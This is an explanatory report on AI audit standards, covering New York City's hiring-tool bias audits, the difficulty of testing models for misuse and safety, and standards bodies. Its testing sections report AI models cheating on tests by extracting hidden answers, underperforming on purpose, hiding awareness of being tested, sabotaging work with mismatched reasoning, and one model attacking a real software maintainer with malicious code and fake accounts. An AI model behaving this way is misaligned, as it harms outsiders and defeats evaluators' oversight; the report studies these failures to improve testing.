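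In one of the city's worked examples, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. This is an unlikely worst case, since the unknown applicants will not all come from one group. When the researchers assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Even then, the headline result of many audits depends on people the auditor could not classify.

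Comparing audits was difficult too. In 62% of them, the researchers could not identify the job the employer used the tool for. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the most selected group's rate is the denominator. Auditors had disagreed about which groups were eligible to be the comparison group. Several employers' reports on tools from HireVue, a candidate-screening company, contained many identical figures, probably because they drew on the same analysis. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had overwritten the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address.

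Auditors and vendors were often more confident than the data justified. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm failed a tool on anything.

### Two years of weak enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The department enforcing the law had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

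Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement. They add that the 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The department was therefore checking employers that had posted something, and could not have caught one that ignored the law altogether.

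The department mostly waited for complaints, but complaints rarely reached it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer. DLA Piper reports that when the department reviewed the 32 companies, it used neither its formal investigation workbook nor the help available from the city's technology office.

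The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence was a weak argument, since so few complaints were getting through. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints, staff training and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the possible violations that the Comptroller had found.

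Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement. I think the text better supports the Comptroller's reading, because it lets the city's lawyers go to court over violations and does not mention complaints.

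Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, has become the department's commissioner since that reply, taking over around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has gained funding, staff and a data-analysis division. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, the AI strategy Levine set out in autumn 2026 centres on enforcing existing laws. It is too early to say how much of this effort will go into hiring audits, since pricing and subscriptions have also been priorities.

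Federal policy is moving the other way. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the Trump administration is attacking the rules on disparate impact, which cover practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. The ratios reported under Local Law 144 have consequences only through other laws, so weaker federal enforcement would leave more to state and city law. Local Law 144 also takes its race and sex categories from workforce reports that the EEOC has proposed to end. If those reports end, the city might have to write its own categories.

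### Is the problem audit laws, or this one?

The record so far is poor. I think the city's loose drafting of this scheme explains most of the evidence better than the idea that compulsory audits do not work. Many of the failures come from specific provisions. The narrow reading of "substantially assist", the median score, the pooling of data and the loose treatment of test data are all in the department's rules, not the statute, so the department could presumably tighten them without a new City Council vote.

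Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any tool that produces a simple score or ranking of applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the result. That would remove most of the ambiguity about who has to comply. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool, and would have the city publish all audits in one place and in a standard format. This would make it easy to identify employers without a registered audit.

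Better drafting would not fix everything. Auditors would still lack some data on race, because applicants can decline to give it and the city does not let auditors infer it. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the law's loose definition of a covered tool, and other legislatures will face similar pressure. The department also failed at enforcement, missing problems that the Comptroller's staff found under the same law.

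The most obvious addition to the law is a pass mark, which Wright and colleagues suggest even though any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary. A pass mark alone could backfire, because an employer that expected to fail would have more reason to claim that the law did not apply or to choose flattering data. The scope and data rules would therefore need fixing first.

New York's experience also cannot show that a stricter law would reduce discrimination, because nobody has comparable figures from before 2023 or from the employers that posted nothing. The published ratios do not show how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants, so someone who finds a ratio of 0.75 cannot tell whether asking for a human reviewer would improve their chances. Wright and colleagues would require employers to publish figures for the alternative process as well.

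## Why is there no agreed test for misuse or for safety?

Testers who look for misuse and safety problems mostly have to judge events that have not happened yet, whereas an auditor of a hiring tool counts decisions the tool has already made. Misuse means someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. A safety failure means the system does harm that nobody asked for. Testers cannot stage a real chemical attack to see whether a model helps, so they measure something easier, such as how well the model answers questions on the subject, and then have to argue that the result is relevant to the real danger.

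### Exams, refusals and practice attacks

The cheapest test for misuse is a multiple-choice exam. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model from Meta, used one called WMDP, which has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, covering knowledge that could have both harmful and legitimate uses. The model answered 78.1% of the biology questions and 64.6% of the chemistry questions correctly. Nobody has established what score would be dangerous, so the assessment compared the model with three others that anyone can download. Those scored between 83.2% and 86.4% in biology and between 65.9% and 76.5% in chemistry.

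That is decent evidence that the model adds little to the knowledge already available. But if each developer can justify a release by comparing it with the previous developer's, scores across the whole field could rise without any single release failing. Picking the right answer on an exam also doesn't show that a model can help a novice whose experiment has gone wrong. A low score on such an exam offers some reassurance, but the exam can't offer any once models score above 80%.

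In a refusal test, the tester sends harmful requests and counts how many the model declines. *ChemSafetyBench* (Han, Tang and colleagues, 2024) scored models on both the accuracy and the safety of their answers about chemistry. But honest chemists often ask questions that an attacker would also ask.

Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, released a benchmark called DualChem in October 2026 to study these ambiguous questions. It worked with CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, to develop the benchmark. Experts compiled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models. Typical accuracy was near 50% and the best models reached about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

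Scale also found large differences between the models' and the experts' assessments of how risky each question was. Models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such relationship.

Neither finding is easy to turn into a pass mark. A chemist would want the accuracy figure to be higher, while a security official might want it lower. Answering can also be the right choice. One of Scale's examples is a question about how to synthesise a protein, using a process that could produce something useful or harmful. Scale wanted to study how much uplift a novice gets from a model, but DualChem measures the quality of the answers, not what a novice could do with them.

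A refusal test also covers only the wordings that the tester tried. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. These inputs get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. A model could refuse every question on a benchmark and still comply with harmful requests from an attacker who used such a technique.

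Testers need a model's safeguards off to find out what it can do, and on to find out whether the safeguards work. A standard would have to include both tests and keep their results separate.

Agent tasks come closer to real misuse. The tester gives the model a computer and a goal, such as retrieving a protected file from a practice network, and sees whether it succeeds. UK AISI has tested seven models on two practice networks of its own. In spring 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attacks. Such a result is hard to dismiss because the model carried out the attack. But a practice network may lack the staff and alarms of a real company, and the method suits hacking much better than biology, where a person has to do the laboratory work.

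### Trials with people

The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials. Researchers give some people an AI model, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a large trial of this kind in the summer of 2025 and published it the next year as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet only. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus.

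Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed the whole workflow, so the main measure showed no sign of uplift. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a gap that would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

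That interval runs from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling, so "no uplift" would be too strong a conclusion. So few people finished the workflow that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The trial also doesn't show what a trained biologist would gain. Its participants used models that are now well over a year old, and a regulator deciding about a model due for release next month can't wait for a new trial.

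### Why failing to find an ability proves little

A test result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out what a model can do. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. A tester who allows one attempt will almost certainly report a failure, while one who allows 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one success.

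Better prompts, extra software tools or further training can also change the result. Tests therefore give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because a failure shows only that this tester, with this budget, did not bring out the ability.

Standard tests cap how much computing power an AI agent may use. UK AISI raised those caps and found that this changed the agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier AI appeared to advance. Two competent testers can therefore reach different results for the same model, and the one who allows less computing power will usually report the more reassuring result. This gives a developer who pays for the test an incentive to prefer a low cap. A standard could set the same cap for every tester, which would make results comparable, but attackers could still use more computing power than the cap allows.

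Models may also underperform on purpose. In 2025 UK AISI compared ten methods of detecting this. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, took another approach with OpenAI's GPT-5. Before the model's release, METR used an AI system to review its written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This conclusion depends on the written reasoning accurately reflecting how the model reached its answers.

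Cheating distorts results in the other direction. METR (2026) tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on software tasks before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The final score depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

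Whether a success achieved by cheating should count depends on what the test is for. Such a success is poor evidence that a model can write good software, but finding and exploiting a flaw in a test is a kind of hacking skill.

### Tests that wear out

A good test may not stay good for long. Its questions or answers can get into the data that developers train models on, which is called contamination, and scores then partly measure memory. A test can also become saturated, meaning that the best models all score close to the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them.

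SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was a standard measure of coding ability. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, said in February 2026 that it had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which made scores too high, and many of the automated checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which made scores too low. As a result, nobody could tell how good a model was from its score. A law that named this benchmark in 2025 would have required companies to use a test that one of its creators abandoned the next year.

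Keeping the questions secret helps with contamination, and Scale has held back the DualChem data for this reason. But secret questions can also have faulty marking, and fewer people can notice it.

Saturation is harder to fix because the replacement test has to be more difficult. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of the tasks that a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). As models began to complete nearly all of them, the estimates came to depend on a few of the longest tasks and on the statistical model used to calculate them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the estimates for recent models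 by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart of time horizons might soon be obsolete. METR replaced it in November with a version that includes much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

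Long tasks are expensive to build because METR needs people to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates the cost of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Two people would have to attempt each task, which would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months on METR's original chart. At that pace, tasks twice as long would stay useful for only about four more months.

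Many important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Experts had to read and judge each design, which is slow, and a different group might have judged them differently. Software tasks with automatic checks are easier to turn into a standard, but they leave out the work that depends most on judgement.

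### A million uses a day

Discrimination appears as a difference in average outcomes between groups, so a test using a few thousand applications can reveal it. A safety failure may matter even if it is so rare that a test can easily miss it.

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its uses, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

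(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the tester has not ruled out 1%. If people use the model a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day.

The tester would need three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day at that level of use. Checking them at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. Another AI system could do the checking, but the result would depend on how often that system misses a failure.

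These figures are optimistic because they assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Test prompts tend to be similar to each other. If 300 prompts are variations on ten situations, and the model behaves the same way in every version of a situation, the tester effectively has only ten trials. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 26%.

Real use also differs from the tests because attackers look for the inputs that cause failures. Once one of them posts a working jailbreak online, thousands of others can copy it, so failures can come in bursts even when the average failure rate is low.

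### When a model recognises a test

The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines this assumption. An incident at UK AISI in July 2026 shows how hard the effect is to measure.

UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could complete hacking exercises. Its *Incident Report* explains that it ran such tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to find out what models could do in the hands of an attacker. This tests a model's capabilities thoroughly, but it also meant that a misbehaving model could reach real people. Across 122 attempts at two exercises, the institute found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical report, as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI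 cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these cases to its model Claude Mythos 5, in 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. During the attack, the model described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

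To investigate whether the model had simply made a mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They edited the model's notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in three of 25 runs.

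This is a problem for any standard that relies mainly on asking models questions, because a tester who had only asked Mythos 5 about the rules would have passed it, even though it went on to break them.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% of runs or fewer, including Anthropic's newer models Mythos 5.1 (0.3%) and Opus 5.5 (zero).

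The newer models may have behaved better because Anthropic had trained them better, or because they recognised that the scenarios were a test of alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. The newer models were much more likely to realise they were being tested than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about which one matters more.

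Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated responses. It may have attacked targets it took to be imaginary, and might hold back in a real network. So the researchers cannot correct for awareness by assuming that every model behaves worse outside the test.

The zero for Opus 5.5 may also be due to the small number of runs. A rate of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 implies at least 286 runs. If the institute ran Opus 5.5 about that many times, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% by the 3/n rule, and higher if runs of the same scenario tended to end the same way.

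Testers usually check whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading its written reasoning, which may be incomplete. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how Anthropic examined the internal workings of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, the model suspected a test without writing this down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the share was highest in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of an AI system, such as those about resisting shutdown.

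Even the identity of the user can matter. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing whom the model appeared to be talking to. With staff of AI companies, models tended to answer more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but they affect exactly the people who do much of the testing. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer do, Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

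Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should get realistic cases by sampling a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that samples of ordinary use do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both seem right, since a model may recognise an artificial test, and a sample of ordinary use will not include a failure that has never occurred there.

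### What tests have caught

Testing is still worth doing because a single observed failure proves that the failure can happen, however few trials there were, although a clean result supports only a weak conclusion. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has described its situation as a simulation. The July incident supports this, since Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and attacked anyway.

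Tests have found problems before release. METR detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating while it was still evaluating the model, which gave prospective users a reason not to take the model's success on a task at face value. In May 2025 Anthropic's own tests left it unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give people with basic technical training significant help with weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Although the tests had not shown that the model was dangerous, Anthropic treated the lack of a clear pass as a reason for caution. A regulator could write the same rule into a standard without first deciding how much help is too much.

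Tests can also reveal conduct, such as sabotage, that users who see only the finished work could miss. UK AISI tested whether Anthropic's models would continue sabotage that was already under way, and compared their written reasoning with what they told users. It found that when Mythos Preview did continue, its reasoning did not match its conduct in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Anthropic models.

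The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that pre-release tests are useful but argues that they cannot be the main safeguard. It would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission to operate. A first stage with 10,000 users would produce more trials in a few days than most testers can run, and under realistic conditions. Someone would still have to check the results, and any failure would affect real people.

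## Why have standards bodies, companies and auditors not settled on common practice?

Auditors could agree on some parts of a standard without solving any of the technical problems of testing. For example, they could all state how long they had access to a model, who chose them and when their conclusions expire. Most published evaluations of frontier models have left this information out. Most of the many guidance documents cover how a company should organise its work or how a tester should run a benchmark, and leave others to decide what counts as a pass.

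### What NIST has published

One of the best-known of these documents is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The framework is voluntary and divides a company's work on AI risk into four functions: govern (setting out who is responsible), map (identifying what could go wrong and for whom), measure (testing) and manage (acting on the results). It does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, so two banks could follow it, find the same gap between groups in the same lending tool, and make opposite decisions about using it.

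Nearly four years later, on 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". SI stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses in some places instead of AI. The White House had already shaped the revision by telling NIST, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A company that built its discrimination audits on the 2023 text will have to check whether the new one still supports them.

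NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on testing, known as AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft in January 2026 and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The draft explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the result, but it covers only automated benchmarks. Civil rights groups responded with a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which they hoped would help "strengthen and expand" the work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on research into how reliably AI agents perform.

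A third draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), instead describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a notice from the body that coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, presents this as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". Tailored assessments make sense because a hospital's needs differ from a bank's, but two companies that follow the method will often get results that nobody can compare.

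### Certifying a company or testing a model

International standards bodies have made more progress on standards for managing AI than on standards for testing it. In 2023 the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, keep records and correct problems. An outside firm can audit the organisation against the standard and issue a certificate. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifying firms, including the competence of their auditors.

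These certificates cover a company's procedures, whereas a test measures what a model does. Suppose a company applies for a certificate and sells a CV-screening tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. The certifier would check that someone at the company was responsible for the risk of discrimination, that the company had measured it, and that managers had followed their own process in responding to the result. If they had judged 0.75 acceptable and recorded their reasons, the company could get its certificate without changing the tool. A start-up whose tool had a ratio of 0.95 could fail the same audit because it had no paperwork.

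A test result can lapse as soon as the developer changes the model, but a certified procedure that requires a new test after every change still applies. Standards bodies can also agree on procedures more easily, because their members only have to accept that companies should assess their risks and can leave open how much risk is too much. This is probably why the management standard came first, but a buyer who sees the certificate still needs the test results.

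### What governments test together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members have run joint tests since then. The US and British institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

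In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. Much of it concerns elicitation. If a tester rewrites a prompt until the model does well on 500 questions, then reports the score on the same 500, the score will be too high because the prompt has been fitted to those questions. The network suggests using two to five questions to explore, 70–80% of the questions to tune the prompt, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

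The advice is sound, but it leaves fewer questions to measure with. For a score s on n questions, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √( s(1 − s)/n )

A model that scores 70% on a 500-question test has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If 75% of the questions are set aside for tuning, the margin on the remaining 125 is about 8 points, so a 70% score is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 62% to 78%. The method for calculating this uncertainty is also unsettled. NIST has proposed a different statistical model, which in many cases estimates the uncertainty more precisely, and illustrated it with results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks.

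A harder choice is whether to give every model the same prompt. Identical prompts make results easier to compare, but a prompt that suits one model may fail to show what another can do. The network advises evaluators to decide based on the purpose of the test. Two evaluators could therefore follow the guidance and report different scores for the same model.

The guidance also leaves out most of the tests that matter for misuse and safety, including red-teaming, tests of AI agents, trials of human uplift, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It does not cover how to interpret results. The British institute's replays of Mythos 5's attack on a software project would be out of scope because they both tested an agent and measured its propensity to attack. In November 2026, NIST began to fill one gap with a draft on uplift, announced in *Towards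 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

### What evaluation reports leave out

Without common rules, companies and evaluators decide for themselves what to publish. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, released between October 2023 and February 2025. Developers wrote some of them, and outside bodies such as METR wrote others. The paper scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on how fully it covered each of six features. The scores measured only the reporting, so a report could get full marks for stating that nobody had reviewed the work.

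| What the report should explain | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested, and for what purpose | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access, computing power and time they had | 0.35 |
| How the company chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Only seven of the 20 reports described the evaluators' access or resources. Someone reading that a model had failed to complete a dangerous task usually could not tell whether the testers had spent three days or three months on it. Three reports mentioned conflicts of interest or how anyone was selected or paid, but these mostly described people recruited to provide a human comparison, not the evaluators. No report gave criteria for when its findings would be out of date.

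The reports' scores varied a lot, even within one company. Four documents from Google DeepMind averaged between 0.56 and 1.44 across the six features and three general principles, such as stating limitations. Reports from Mistral and on DeepSeek's R1 model averaged 0.22. The joint US-British government reports did better than most, at about 1.2, but even they scored zero for disclosing how evaluators were chosen and paid.

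Existing rules did little to encourage better reporting. Staufer and colleagues also looked at 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary guidance and company policies. Eight required or recommended disclosures about the integrity of the process, such as how a company selects its evaluators. Only two required or recommended disclosures about access and resources. Under most of these frameworks, a developer could therefore say less about a disappointing result without breaking any rule.

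The sample was small and the researchers selected it themselves. All the reports are more than a year and a half old, so some developers may well disclose more today. But the averages for access and payment are so low that a few generous or harsh scores would not change the conclusion.

To fix this, the researchers propose an "audit card", a checklist that evaluators could add to an existing report. Completing it would take overworked evaluators some time, and readers would still need a way to check that the answers were true, but the evaluators already have the facts it requires.

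### Access, secrets and credentials

Evaluators can't describe model access they were never given. Two of the ten evaluation experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues pointed out that developers grant outsiders access to their models voluntarily. This puts evaluators in a weak position to demand better terms. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary customer.

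Developers have reason to limit auditors' access. Full access could expose how they train their models, and a leak could help a competitor or an attacker. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, accept that auditors may have to sign confidentiality agreements, but suggest making the agreements public so that readers know what the auditors were not allowed to say. They also suggest placing auditors inside the company, with free access to its engineers. They doubt that auditors could win these terms in private negotiations, which is one reason they want an outside body to set them.

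Trade secrets need not prevent an audit, since accountants routinely read confidential ledgers. They are more of an obstacle to a common test, because several auditors have to see the same questions and compare results. Security concerns make sharing the questions harder still. Questions that test weapons knowledge have to stay secret, because publishing them could help an attacker. A government body could hold the questions and run the test itself, which would work for a handful of dangerous subjects but probably not for every hiring tool on the market.

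It is also hard to tell who is competent to do the testing. Three of the ten experts said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for firms that certify management systems, but there is no common equivalent for people who test models. An accreditation body normally checks that a laboratory can carry out a defined procedure and get reliable results. Until there is an agreed procedure for, say, measuring a model's tendency to sabotage its user's work, the body has little to check. California will face the same problem as it sets up its own register of AI auditors.

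### Models that change faster than standards

Manheim and colleagues point out that in less than a year ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then began to accept and generate images. A safety standard written for the first version would not have covered images. They also give an example that required no change to the model. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several instances of a language model to pursue a goal over many steps. Earlier audits of the model had not tested for this use.

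International standards take about three years to develop, according to an estimate NTIA cites. METR estimates that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, it would increase 512-fold in three years, and at half that rate, about 23-fold. If a committee began by choosing suitable test tasks, they would probably be far too easy by the time it published the standard. European standards bodies are already late with the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act.

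Slow procedures give small companies, civil rights groups and other countries time to object. A faster process could easily favour large developers, which have staff to send to every meeting. NIST can produce a draft more quickly than an international committee, but its guidance is voluntary and, as the White House's instructions showed, open to political direction.

### Whether to standardise now

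The argument for moving quickly is that nobody can enforce a rule without a common measure. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, lists "No common measuring stick" first among the problems to be solved. Under the proposal, NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish this scale within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents.

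The proposal is modelled on how the US government classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. There is no comparable quantity for AI. Six months may be enough to define the levels, but the agencies would still need tests to decide which level a model belongs to, and evaluators have not agreed on those tests. The proposal is more persuasive about safeguards. Even before good tests exist, companies could agree on what protection a model at each level needs, and treat a model as belonging to the higher level when they can't tell.

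Manheim and colleagues argue that the current rush to write standards is "actively harmful", because inconsistent documents pile up and no one has the authority to withdraw the old ones. A fixed limit also becomes a target. If a rule allows a bias score of up to 10, and reducing bias costs money, a company has a reason to stop at 9.9. Details of a published test can leak into training data, so that a model learns to pass it. They also worry that developers who repeatedly test advanced models against simple audits could end up training the models to deceive auditors.

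They are just as critical of standards that companies write for themselves. They argue that it would be unacceptable for a business to choose its own accounting rules, and they see industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, as a way for developers to keep control of the criteria. They want companies to take part without being in charge.

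One proposed solution is a standing AI Audit Standards Board, similar to the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets accounting rules for US companies and issues guidance as new questions arise. Companies, auditors, regulators and the public would have a say. The board would set broad principles, such as openness about training data, add minimum rules, and revise the rules as models changed. Specialist groups would handle uses such as medicine and policing. Auditors would have to report the failures they found even if the company had already fixed them, since a problem patched during an audit suggests that others remain.

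Some of the paper's warnings have held up well. For example, leaked problems were one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. But the paper offers little direct evidence that AI standards have caused harm, and relies mostly on comparisons with other industries. It also does not show that companies would behave better with no standard while everyone waited for the board.

Accounting is also an awkward precedent. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, US accounting practice allowed a company to keep certain partnerships off its books if outside investors supplied at least 3% of the capital, and Enron built partnerships around that threshold. This fits the warning about limits becoming targets. But the Financial Accounting Standards Board had existed since 1973, and it replaced the approach only in 2003, after the scandal. A standing board can update its rules but may not do so in time. Manheim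 and colleagues themselves say that a board would not solve industry capture.

New York's hiring audits are probably a better guide to what a board could do. The city gave every auditor the same formula, but the auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A body responsible for answering auditors' questions could have settled this with a single ruling.

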